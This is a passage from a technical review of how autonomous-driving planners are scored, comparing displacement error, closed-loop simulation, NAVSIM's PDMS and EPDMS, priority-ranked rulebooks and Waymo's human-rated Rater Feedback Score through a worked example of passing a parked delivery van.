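The closed-loop scores are also imperfect. The recorded human trajectory scored only 80 in reactive traffic, partly because the simulator's controller sometimes drifted from it. The reactive vehicles stick to the centre of their lanes and behave too passively. PDM-Closed chooses its trajectories with a formula that closely resembles the benchmark's scoring formula. Its score of 92 therefore doesn't mean that it drives better than a person.

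### Later comparisons

*LaWanle* (2026) calls the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results well documented, but some of the later evidence is thin. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between the published L2 errors of seven end-to-end planners and their driving scores on Bench2Drive. A negative correlation is the desired result, because lower errors should go with higher driving scores. But the p-value was 0.43, meaning that if the two measures were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear 43% of the time.

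The seven pairs of scores in their table actually give a correlation of about −0.14, which is also not significant. The negative sign depends on TCP, an older planner that came last on both measures. Without TCP, the correlation is about +0.37, so among the other six, planners with larger errors tended to drive better. With only seven planners, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The comparison therefore doesn't support using L2 error to rank planners, but it can't rule out a moderate relationship. Wang and colleagues found a much stronger relationship for a rule-based open-loop score.

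A related problem affects forecasts of other road users. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected several forecasting models to two planners and ran them in 50 interactive nuPlan scenes. One planner used only the most likely future, while the other planned for several.

With the more cautious planner, perfect forecasts gave the best driving score, 0.881 out of 1, and simple extrapolation of each road user's motion gave the worst, 0.748. Forecast accuracy therefore helped at the extremes, but among the learned models it was a poor predictor of the driving score. AutoBot-Mini had twice the average error of the full AutoBot model but scored slightly higher, 0.805 against 0.790. The learned model with the best driving score, MTR-Mini, ranked only fifth for accuracy.

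Even with perfect forecasts, the car crashed in six scenes (12%) with the planner that considered one future and in one scene (2%) with the other planner. With so few crashes, small differences between models mean little. The similar mismatch in *Measuring What Matters*, mentioned earlier, appeared in a larger test of 9,059 scenarios.

### Why a close match can drive badly

Part of the mismatch arises because the recording contains only one manoeuvre, not because ground truth is missing. The score penalises a planner for choosing another lane or waiting behind the van, even if both are acceptable. A test that listed every acceptable manoeuvre could measure the distance to the nearest one. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) moves towards this by giving each scene at least three reference manoeuvres, including scored alternatives to the recorded path. Somebody still has to decide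 which alternatives to include and how many points to give each.

The other causes would remain even if a perfect driver had made every recording. Distance, like the usual losses in imitation learning, does not measure the consequences of an error.

An open-loop test also starts every plan from a position that the human driver reached, so it can't reveal the compounding errors described earlier.

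A developer also cannot simply use the recording to grade plans that start from other positions. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the driver-assistance system openpilot to closed-loop driving, points out that the recorded driver was in a different place, at a different time and in a different phase of the traffic than the car being graded. The project therefore used the recording only to decide where in the lane the car should be. A planner trained for longer on recordings had the lowest displacement error of its family but added the most at-fault failures in closed-loop tests, although the effect on its overall score was too small to distinguish from chance.

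In an open-loop test, other road users don't respond to the plan either. If the ego vehicle plans to enter a narrow gap first, the test can't show whether the oncoming driver would have slowed down. Knowing the best manoeuvre in the original encounter wouldn't reveal how that driver would respond to a different one. Closed-loop tests with replayed traffic have the same weakness. In the *Lao Siji* tests, making the car stop in exactly the same place as the human driver, and for the same length of time, produced no clear improvement. If the car set off slightly late, a replayed vehicle could hit it from behind.

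*Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further cause: a plan can lie close to the recording and still be physically difficult to follow. Suppose a plan has ten positions per second, alternately 10 cm to the left and right of the recorded path. Its ADE is 10 cm, the same as for a smooth path 10 cm to one side. But following the zigzag would require a sideways acceleration of about 40 m/s², roughly four times gravity.

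Zhang and colleagues smoothed the middle of each plan and left the endpoint unchanged. In closed-loop tests on 34 scenes, this raised the score from 23.1 to 39.6 for VaVAM, a planner built on a video-generation model, and from 27.8 to 37.3 for UniAD. The average distance from the human path changed by only 3 cm, and for UniAD it increased.

They also found that VaVAM's plans were closer to the human path in runs that ended in a collision (median distance 1.2 m) than in runs that finished the route (2.0 m). This is weaker evidence than the smoothing experiment, which compares the same planner on the same scenes. Here the scenes may have differed in difficulty, and a run that ends early gives the car less time to drift from the human path.

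### Waymo's scaling study

The best evidence for open-loop measures comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of one basic design on up to 447,000 hours of human driving. The models learned to predict the movements of the ego vehicle and other road users. Their training loss was lower when they gave a higher probability to the recorded movements.

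As Baniodeh and colleagues increased training computation, the loss fell steadily. So did minADE, the average displacement error of whichever predicted trajectory was closest to the recording. They then adapted models of different sizes to plan the ego vehicle's movements along a given route, and ran them in 30-second simulations where some of the surrounding road users replayed their recorded movements and others could react. Models trained with more computation also failed less often in these simulations. The researchers conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

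Part of this agreement comes from the definition of failure. A run failed if the planner caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. A planner that waited safely behind a van while the recorded driver passed it could therefore fail. Models that predict human driving more accurately should do better on such a test, whether or not they drive more safely. The published curve combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

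*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) provides some independent support, using measures that don't depend on matching a human driver. Its imitation-trained models collided and left the road less often as the training data grew, although the gains levelled off at around 20,000 scenes.

Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a mismatch between distance and driving quality because they compared planners with different designs, sizes and training objectives. They didn't test this explanation, though it is plausible for Wang and colleagues' seven planners. It can't explain the IDM result, where Dauner and colleagues changed only the maximum acceleration, or the extra failures after longer training in the *Lao Siji* tests. Using one family of models removes some sources of disagreement, but a developer still has to check that distance and driving quality improve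 together.

### When distance is useful

Distance is most useful for comparing versions of one planner that differ only in size or amount of training data. A developer could use it to discard weak versions before running slower closed-loop tests, provided that distance correlated with closed-loop results in earlier versions. A sudden increase in distance on routine roads can also reveal a software fault, since it is usually clear what the car should do there.

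How a developer measures the error also matters. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) tested versions of one planner that outputs steering, throttle and braking. Errors in the resulting positions predicted closed-loop success better than errors in the controls. Dauner and colleagues recommend focusing on roughly the first two seconds of a plan, which affect how the car drives before it replans. They consider longer forecasts useful for simulating other traffic, where the aim is to predict what people will do.

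Guan and colleagues conclude that, when choosing between planners, displacement error alone gives limited evidence of safe driving or of driving that people would approve of. Some benchmarks therefore give it a smaller role. The score in *nuReasoning* (2026) is zero if the plan causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. Otherwise, similarity to the human driver counts for 50%, progress 30% and comfort 20%.

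Under this formula, the plan that hits the van would score zero. The plan to stop behind it would score only 0.2 out of 1 if it earned full marks for comfort and none for progress or similarity. A plan that copied the recorded pass and earned full marks for comfort and progress would score 1, even if the driver had pulled out when they couldn't see far enough ahead.

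## Scoring a planner by written rules and their priorities

A benchmark can also score each plan against written rules instead of the recorded trajectory. A plan scores zero if it hits somebody or leaves the road. Otherwise it earns points for progress, safe distances and a smooth ride. Waiting behind the van and passing it can then both score well. But somebody has to decide how much each rule counts, and that decision matters most where the rules conflict.

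### The PDM Score

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a rule-based score for planners that work from camera images and laser scans. The planner receives one moment of a real recording and submits a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then drives the car along it while everybody else repeats their recorded movements. The planner can't revise its plan on the way, so this is still a kind of open-loop test. The PDM Score, or PDMS, is

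PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) ÷ 12

| Part | What it checks | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Hitting a road user gives 0, and hitting one object such as a traffic cone gives 0.5 | 0, 0.5 or 1 |
| DAC, drivable area compliance | Every corner of the car stays on a lane, junction or parking area | 0 or 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | The car is never within 0.9 seconds of a collision, assuming it keeps its speed and heading | 0 or 1 |
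| C, comfort | Acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) stay within limits | 0 or 1 |
| EP, ego progress | Distance covered along the route, as a share of a reference distance | 0 to 1 |

These thresholds come from *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that hits a pedestrian scores zero however smooth it is. Because the other road users can't react, NC excludes some collisions, such as those while the ego vehicle is standing still.

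NAVSIM measures progress against the distance that PDM-Closed, the simple rule-based planner described earlier, could cover in the same scene without crashing or leaving the road. It treats this distance as an approximate safe maximum. Human drivers often cover less. In NAVSIM's training scenes they score 88.0 out of 100 for progress and almost full marks for everything else, which gives them a PDMS of 94.9. nuPlan's closed-loop score instead divides the car's progress by the recorded driver's.

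This reference is unreliable in cases like the parked van because PDM-Closed never moves into another lane. When the only way forward is round an obstacle, the supposed maximum is roughly the distance to the obstacle.

The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan challenge. *Towards learning-based planning* describes nuPlan's scoring as an initial proposal that its developers tuned by hand. NAVSIM's developers rescored the entries to their 2024 challenge with equal weights, and the top three stayed the same. This suggests that the ranking is fairly stable, but it doesn't show that the weights express a sensible trade-off.

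Comparing crashes with standing still, as Knox and colleagues do, exposes a flaw in this score. A plan that makes no progress but gets full marks otherwise scores 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58. A planner that drove perfectly in seven scenes out of twelve and crashed in the other five would have the same average. Current planners crash far less often than that, so the flaw does little harm when a developer only wants to rank them. It matters more when the score is also used for training, as in Hydra-MDP.

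### The extended score and its human filter

The extended version, EPDMS, comes from Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. *DriveWLA* (2026) gives the formula as

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) ÷ 16

The new parts are:

- DDC, driving direction compliance, is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how far the car drives against the direction of traffic.
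- TLC, traffic light compliance, is 0 if the car runs a red light.
- LK, lane keeping, is 0 if the car stays too far from the centre of its lane for too long. It doesn't apply at junctions.
- HC, history comfort, checks that the plan continues the car's earlier motion smoothly.
- EC, extended comfort, checks that successive plans agree with each other.

EPDMS also has a human filter, which waives a penalty if the recorded driver broke the same rule in the same scene. For each part m, *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) defines it as

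filtered score = 1 if m(human) = 0, and m(planner) otherwise

The filter covers every part except EC. *DriveFuture* (2026) gives two reasons for the filter: labels can be wrong, and some manoeuvres that break a rule are necessary in context.

Dauner and colleagues left traffic lights out of PDMS because wrong labels so often made human drivers appear to run red lights. nuPlan's developers had inferred the state of each light from how traffic moved, and their labels were only 68.7% accurate when checked against hand-labelled frames. Without a filter, a planner could lose all its points for driving through a green light that the data recorded as red. But the filter can't distinguish a wrong label from a driver who really ran the light, so in both cases a planner can drive through without a penalty.

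Developers still report both scores, as *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) does, but EPDMS results aren't always comparable. DriveFuture marks older results as EPDMS* because NAVSIM's developers later corrected how the official software applied the filter. The filter also doesn't apply to the synthetic follow-up scenes added in a harder version of the test, according to *WA-JEPA* (2026).

### Waiting and passing under each score

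The van example shows how much these details matter. Suppose the following:

- The ego vehicle is travelling at 7 m/s (25 km/h), and its front bumper is 21 m behind the van. Each lane is 3 m wide, and no oncoming car appears in the recording.
- To wait, it brakes evenly and stops after 14 m.
- To pass, it keeps its speed, covers 28 m in the four seconds and moves 2.4 m sideways, which puts its centre in the oncoming lane.
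- PDM-Closed, which has to stay behind the van, covers 17.5 m.
- Both plans are smooth enough for full comfort marks.

Waiting scores 14 ÷ 17.5 = 0.8 for progress. Passing would score 1.6, but NAVSIM caps the value at 1. Both plans meet the time-to-collision limit. The waiting car's time to collision always exceeds 2.8 seconds, and the passing car has left the van's path by the time the two are within 0.9 seconds of each other. Passing meets the drivable-area rule because the oncoming lane counts as drivable area. The PDMS is (5 + 2 + 4) ÷ 12 = 0.92 for waiting and 1 for passing.

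EPDMS reverses the result. nuPlan gives a car zero for driving direction if it covers more than 6 m against traffic within one second, and 0.5 if it covers 2 to 6 m. If EPDMS keeps these limits, a car passing at 7 m/s gets zero for driving direction, and the whole plan scores zero as a result. Waiting scores (4 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 16 = 0.94.

The human filter can reverse it again. If the recorded driver passed in the same way, the filter removes the penalties for driving direction and lane keeping.

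| Score | Waiting | Passing | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.92 | 1.00 | Passing |
| EPDMS without the filter | 0.94 | 0 | Waiting |
| EPDMS, recorded driver passed | 0.94 | 1.00 | Passing |
| EPDMS, recorded driver waited | 0.94 | 0 | Waiting |

The street and the two plans are the same in every row, but with the filter, the result depends on what one driver happened to do, which a rule-based score was supposed to avoid. None of the four results depends on how far the ego vehicle could see round the bend, because the checks use the traffic in the recording. A blind pass that happened to meet nobody therefore scores as well as one with a clear view.

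The speed of the pass also affects the score. At 5 m/s the car covers 5 m against the traffic in one second, so its driving-direction score is 0.5. If the recorded driver also passed at 5 m/s, the human score is 0.5 too. The filter applies only when the human score is exactly zero, so the penalty remains. Passing then scores at most 0.5, while even a waiting plan with no progress would score 11 ÷ 16, or 0.69. A planner that copied a slow and possibly more careful driver would score lower than one that copied a fast driver.

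If the car has already stopped 3 m behind the van, PDM-Closed can't cover 5 m without a collision. NAVSIM discards low progress scores when the reference distance is under 5 m. If discarding the score means the car gets full marks for progress, waiting has a PDMS of 1, the same as passing.

NAVSIM's standard test set would probably exclude this scene anyway. It leaves out scenes where a car that kept its speed and heading would score above 0.8, and here a stationary car would score 1 by staying still. This is a sensible way to remove trivial scenes, and it cut that strategy's average score from about 0.79 to 0.22. But it also removes the moment when a driver stopped behind a van has to decide whether to keep waiting.

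### Do rule-based scores predict closed-loop driving?

The NAVSIM paper compared PDMS with nuPlan's closed-loop score on about 150 variants of simple and learned planners. PDMS matched the closed-loop score better than the usual distance-based score did, partly because PDMS and the closed-loop score use nearly the same checks.

Wang and colleagues made a more independent comparison by collecting published results for eight planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, the closed-loop test in CARLA.

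| Planner | PDMS | NAVSIM progress score | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.02 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.15 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.77 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.15 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.86 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 59.95 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.81 |

The rank correlation between PDMS and the driving score is 0.90, a much closer match than Wang and colleagues found for L2 error. But with only eight planners, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Among the five planners with the highest PDMS, which a developer would be most likely to choose between, the correlation is only 0.6. The eight don't include EvaDrive and AutoVLA, which ranked in opposite orders on these two benchmarks in the earlier section on rewards. Adding them would lower the correlation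 to about 0.65, although their results may come from less carefully matched versions.

SafeDrive drops from third place on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. It has the best scores of the eight planners for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. Wang and colleagues conclude that it drives too cautiously, which has little effect on its score over four seconds but leads to timeouts and penalties for slow driving over a whole route.

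This explanation is plausible, but the paper's data give it limited support. SafeDrive's progress score is the third highest of the eight, above those of VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two planners that overtook it. The driving scores in the comparison also follow a version of the Bench2Drive rules that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting points for it. SafeDrive may still lose points by getting stuck or running out of time, but the published scores don't show whether it does.

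Of the separate checks, progress best predicts the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so that check hardly separates them, and its lower correlation doesn't mean that safety matters less than progress. Wang and colleagues also found that multiplying the scores for avoiding collisions (NC), staying in the drivable area (DAC) and progress (EP), without weights, predicts the driving score as well as the full formula does.

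nuPlan's developers had already noticed a bias towards caution in their own scoring. They write in *Towards learning-based planning* that its "metrics reward conservative driving", because a planner that avoids collisions and stays on the road may outscore one that tries to drive like a person. They call for separate measures for different kinds of scenario. Wang and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for slow driving to NAVSIM and publishing the score for each check alongside the total. A slow-driving penalty would need its own exceptions, or it would push a planner to pass the van whether or not the view was clear.

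### Priorities in place of weights

When rules are weighted, doing well enough on one can make up for doing badly on another. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues propose ranking the rules instead. They worked at nuTonomy, a driverless-car company that used the method in its vehicles.

Each rule in a rulebook is a violation measure, a function that gives 0 to a drive that follows the rule and a larger number to one that breaks it more seriously. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, one of their measures is

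violation = seconds above the limit × (top speed in km/h − 45)

Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h. Car A spends 4 seconds above it and reaches 50 km/h, while car B spends 2 seconds above it and reaches 60 km/h. If we multiply the seconds above the limit by the largest excess speed, car A's violation is 4 × 5 = 20 and car B's is 2 × 15 = 30, so A did better. Censi and colleagues also give a simpler measure that counts only the seconds above the limit, and by that measure B did better. Anyone who writes such a rule therefore makes a judgement about driving when choosing the measure, before ranking the rule against others.

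When every rule has its own rank, the planner compares two trajectories on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. No amount of comfort can therefore make up for a slightly worse collision. Breaking a rule doesn't exclude a trajectory, because the car may face a situation where every option breaks one.

Censi and colleagues use a simulated crash to show how much the ranking matters. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in each lane. The car can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs about 13 m to stop and can't avoid hitting one of them. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more distance to slow down before the impact. If avoiding collisions that are the car's own fault takes priority over avoiding those that others cause, the car stays in its lane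 and hits the vehicle there at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues say this second rulebook captures the logic of responsibility-sensitive safety, a model built on safe-distance formulas.

### What a partial order leaves undecided

A rulebook doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. One example from Censi and colleagues has an obstacle in the lane and four possible trajectories. A value of 1 means the trajectory breaks the rule.

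| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stops at the obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| b: squeezes past within the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| c: crosses the boundary | 0 | 1 | 0 | Second longest |
| d: crosses the boundary on a longer path | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

The rulebook gives blockage the highest priority and path length the lowest. Lane keeping and clearance lie between them, with neither ranked above the other. Trajectories b, c and d are all better than a, and c is better than d because it is shorter. But b is better than c on lane keeping and worse on clearance, so the rulebook ranks neither above the other. Mathematicians call such a ranking a partial order.

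Censi and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a regulator could set the priorities that matter and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to choose one action, so a developer adds priorities until any two options can be compared. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order from best to worst is c, d, b, a. If lane keeping ranks higher, it is b, c, d, a. When Censi and colleagues tested a planner with each ranking, it crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher and squeezed past the stationary vehicle when lane keeping did.

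On the street with the delivery van, the car has no room to pass within its lane, so it must either wait or cross the line. If the blockage rule ranks above lane keeping, the car passes as soon as it can do so without breaking a more important rule. If it ranks below, the car waits for as long as the van stays. Neither ranking makes the car wait ten seconds and then pass, unless the developer writes the blockage rule to apply only after ten seconds. That threshold inside the rule then sets the trade-off between delay and crossing the line.

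Uncertainty causes a similar difficulty for the rule against collisions. Suppose that rule has the highest priority and measures expected harm. With the invented numbers used earlier, passing has a 1 in 10,000 risk of a crash and waiting has none. Waiting would always score better, even if the van stayed all day. Somebody would have to choose a level of risk small enough to ignore before the car could pass.

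In 2019 nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety first but considered the rest of the ranking open to discussion. They wanted regulators rather than engineers to settle the priorities that affect safety and liability, after a public debate.

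### Comparing rulebooks with people's choices

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested whether a rulebook ranks driving as people do in *The Reasonable Crowd*. They simulated 92 traffic scenarios, each with several ways of driving through it, and asked 65 experienced North American drivers to choose the more reasonable of two videos of the same scenario. The drivers made 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs of videos, or about 24 per pair. The researchers combined these choices into a single preferred answer for each pair. The median participant agreed with the combined answers 84.1% of the time.

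Experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without looking at these choices. It left 118 pairs undecided, mostly because it did not rank passing too close to a vehicle on the left as better or worse than passing too close on the right. On the remaining pairs, it matched the combined answer 78.9% of the time. With a small decision tree to settle the undecided pairs, it matched 78.4% of the time overall. A random forest, which is a machine-learning method, reached 82.3% after being trained on the choices themselves.

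The random forest was more accurate than the rulebook, but not necessarily safer. In one pair of videos, the choice was between hitting a vehicle and hitting a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. Of 34 people, 29 considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable, but the random forest picked the other video. The rulebook can't produce that error, because avoiding collisions with vulnerable road users is its highest priority.

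In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote a newer rulebook with 19 rules in groups, such as safety-critical rules and rules about keeping to the road. They tested it on the same choices, leaving out the rules on progress and comfort because the data couldn't support them. With one fixed order of groups, the rulebook matched the combined answers 80.9% of the time. When they chose the best order for each scenario, keeping safety-critical rules at the top, agreement rose to 85.97%.

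In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The fixed rulebook favoured a lane change to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to stay on course, perhaps because the pedestrians had caused the problem. A single order of priorities can't suit both this scenario and one where the car itself moves too close to somebody.

The 86% figure is probably too high a forecast for new scenarios. It equals the best result that any order of the groups could achieve on these data, so it shows how well the orders can fit known choices. Four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs on average, so some orders will fit better by luck.

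Chang and colleagues also changed the wording of individual rules while keeping their priorities the same:

| Change | Verdicts that changed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | – | 80.97% |
| Add up all clearance violations instead of taking the worst one | 6 | 80.92% |
| Use the car's heading, not its future path, to decide which vehicles are in front or to the side | 23 | 81.63% |
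| Require only the car's centre, not the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road | 69 | 78.95% |

The last change is relevant to the van because, in a 3 m lane, a car could move almost 1.5 m sideways and put part of its body in the oncoming lane without breaking the reworded rule.

### Is the remaining gap error or disagreement?

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the 20% mismatch to differences between people, citing the median participant's 84% agreement with the group. But a rulebook could agree with the group more often than a typical person does, and would score 100% if it always predicted the group's answer. A better test is whether the mismatches occur where people disagreed with each other. Helou and colleagues' results for the rulebook with the decision tree allow this test.

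| Share of people who chose the more popular video | Pairs | Agreement with the combined answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% |
| 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% |

These figures imply about 380 mismatches, around 75 of them from pairs where people were almost evenly split. With about 24 answers per pair, a different group of people could easily have reversed the result, so it makes little sense to call the rulebook wrong on those pairs.

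Around 100 mismatches come from pairs where at least nine people in ten agreed, so differences of opinion can't explain them. In one pair, all 14 people preferred a car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to one that passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. Under the rulebook, the first car scored worse, because keeping to the correct side ranks above keeping clear of other vehicles, and even a small violation of the higher rule outweighs a large violation of the lower one. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations below a threshold learned from data. They also found that one clearance rule was too strict about pedestrians on the pavement and that they had no rule about giving way at crosswalks. A developer can correct all of these faults without settling any deep disagreement about driving.

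The other 200 or so mismatches are harder to classify. Some may come from the videos, which didn't always make clear whether a collision had happened. Changing priorities can't remove all of them, since Chang and colleagues still found a 14% mismatch even with the best order for each scenario. The rest must come from the wording of the rules, missing rules, the order within groups, or the choices themselves.

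Neither study measures how people weigh delay against risk. Helou and colleagues' rulebook has no rule about progress, Chang and colleagues had to leave out their progress rule, and viewers found it hard to judge speed from the videos. People's choices in these studies can help a developer decide how much room to leave when passing a van, but not how long to wait before passing it.

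## Scoring a planner by human ratings

Written rules cover only what their writers anticipated and what the data record. Xu and colleagues note that a program can hardly calculate a time to collision for a flock of birds on the road, and that a rule against leaving the road penalises a car that does so briefly to avoid a crash. A person watching the scene can allow for both, so some benchmarks ask people to grade the driving. The benchmark's designers then don't have to weigh rules against each other for every scene, but they must still decide what the raters see, which trajectories they grade, and how to score a plan that nobody graded.

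### How Waymo's raters grade a scene

Xu and colleagues' dataset, WOD-E2E, contains 4,021 driving segments of 20 seconds each, chosen because they are rare. When the team applied its selection method to 6.4 million miles of driving, automatic filters kept about 0.1%, and human reviewers then kept about 30% of that. The scenes include roadworks, animals, cyclists losing control, and overtaking on narrow roads. Waymo has published the ratings for 479 validation scenes but withholds those for 1,505 test scenes.

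Each rated scene goes through three steps:

1. **Choosing the critical moment.** A labeller watches the whole video, decides what the correct driving decision was, and finds the earliest moment when the reason for it is visible. The instructions ask for a moment when the recorded car has already begun to respond.
2. **Choosing the trajectories.** A motion-forecasting model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds. Software sorts them by type of manoeuvre and passes on a varied selection, usually fewer than 12. The labeller picks three, including at least one that seems appropriate.
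3. **Grading.** Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or poor efficiency. Raters can deduct more when several faults combine.

These deductions give similar scores to trajectories with very different faults. Under the listed deductions, a trajectory whose only fault is a collision keeps 8 points, the same as one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress. Raters may well be harsher in practice, but the published rules provide for extra deductions only when a trajectory has more than one fault.

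### From three ratings to a score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a planner's trajectory with the three rated ones at 3 and 5 seconds. Each rated position has a rectangular tolerance zone around it. At 11 m/s or more, the zone allows an error of 1 m sideways and 4 m lengthwise at 3 seconds, and 1.8 m sideways and 7.2 m lengthwise at 5 seconds. The tolerances shrink at lower speeds, to half these values below 1.4 m/s.

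A plan inside the zone gets the trajectory's full rating. Outside it, the score is

rating × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the error divided by the tolerance, taken sideways or lengthwise, whichever is larger. Xu and colleagues take the highest result among the three trajectories, average it over the two times, and raise anything below 4 to 4.

Suppose a plan is 1.2 times the tolerance away from a trajectory rated 10, at both 3 and 5 seconds. It scores 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The table shows how quickly the score falls as the distance grows.

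| Error ÷ tolerance | Near a trajectory rated 10 | Near a trajectory rated 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | 10 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 4.4 |
| 1.3 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 1.4 or more | 4 | 4 |

For a car travelling at 6 m/s, the sideways tolerance at 3 seconds is 0.74 m. Going 30 cm beyond that lowers the score at that moment from 10 to 4.

The tolerance can also give a high score to a plan that crashes. In the earlier displacement example, the recorded driver passed the delivery van at 6 m/s with 2.4 m between the centres of the two vehicles, while one plan moved out only 1.7 m and hit the van. That plan is 0.7 m from the recorded path, which is within the tolerance, so if raters gave the recorded pass 10 points, the plan would also score 10. The plan that stopped safely behind the van is 9 m short of the recorded position, so it would score 4 unless one of the three rated trajectories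 was a similar stop. Raters look for different kinds of behaviour, so they would probably include one, but they might not.

Rowe and colleagues and *NTR* (2026) describe the score differently from Xu and colleagues. They use the rating of the trajectory nearest the plan, not the highest result among the three. Suppose raters had also given 4 points to a trajectory that moved out 1.5 m and hit the van. The plan at 1.7 m is within the tolerance of both this trajectory and the one rated 10, so it would score 10 under Xu and colleagues' description but 4 under the nearest-trajectory rule. *NTR* also applies the minimum of 4 only outside the zones, so a plan that matched a trajectory rated 2 would score 2, whereas Rowe and colleagues give the range as 4 to 10.

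### What the procedure assumes

The procedure relies on each scene having an acceptable answer among the candidates. In the published ratings, the best trajectory in a scene never scores below 6, which Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. But the candidates come from a forecasting model. If the model never generates a trajectory that creeps forward to see past the van, raters can't reward it, and a planner that creeps may get the lowest score, 4. A plan that drives into a wall also gets 4 if it is far from all three trajectories, so the score can't distinguish an excellent manoeuvre that nobody rated from a disastrous one.

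Raters can also see what happened next, because the rating tool lets them move through the scene and compare each candidate with the recorded future movements of other road users. This helps them spot collisions, but they may also judge a decision using information the planner does not have when it decides. The table gives invented ratings for the van on the bend, using the published deductions.

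| How the rater sees the scene | Waiting | Passing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody came, so passing was safe and waiting was slow and too cautious | 8 | 10 |
| The view was too short, so passing was unsafe and waiting was merely slow | 9 | 8 |
| Passing was unsafe and also illegal | 9 | 6 |

Even as hindsight, the recorded future isn't entirely reliable, because other drivers might have reacted differently to a different manoeuvre.

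The choice of critical moment may also reveal part of the answer. The planner receives the car's path, speed and acceleration over the previous four seconds, which show what the driver decided if the car had already started to brake or move out. The rule is understandable, since a planner can't be expected to respond before there is anything to respond to. But the test therefore starts after the recorded driver has decided to act, and making that decision is the difficult part behind the van.

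### How the score compares with displacement error

Xu and colleagues compared the RFS with average displacement error for 19 entries to their leaderboard. Entries with smaller errors tended to have a higher RFS, but only weakly. WayNet had one of the smallest errors, at 2.8 m, but a much lower RFS than most entries. HMVLM had a larger error than many others but one of the higher RFS values, at 7.736.

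They conclude that displacement error isn't enough to judge driving in rare scenes. That is probably right, given the measure's other failures, but a weak correlation between two measures doesn't show which is better. They also tested the RFS by changing a simple planner in three ways that should help: training it on rare scenes, giving it more cameras, and letting it consider several answers. The score rose at each step, from 7.14 to 7.39 overall. This is reassuring, but it shows only that the score matches the researchers' expectations. They didn't compare the score with crashes or closed-loop driving.

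Rowe and colleagues report that the recorded trajectories score only 8.13 out of 10 on the validation scenes. Waymo's own software produced some of those trajectories, because the dataset mixes automated and manual driving. A planner that copied the recordings exactly would also score 8.13, even though its displacement error against them would be zero.

Planners have now reached about the same level. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) reports a score of 8.135 on the hidden test scenes, the best published result, for a planner that adjusts how strongly its written reasoning influences its trajectory. The planner scored 8.30 on 358 validation scenes kept out of training. These scores don't show that it drives better than the driver in the recordings, because the two weren't scored on exactly the same scenes and the planner was trained on the same kind of score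 later used to grade it. A plan can also score 10 while passing uncomfortably close to an obstacle.

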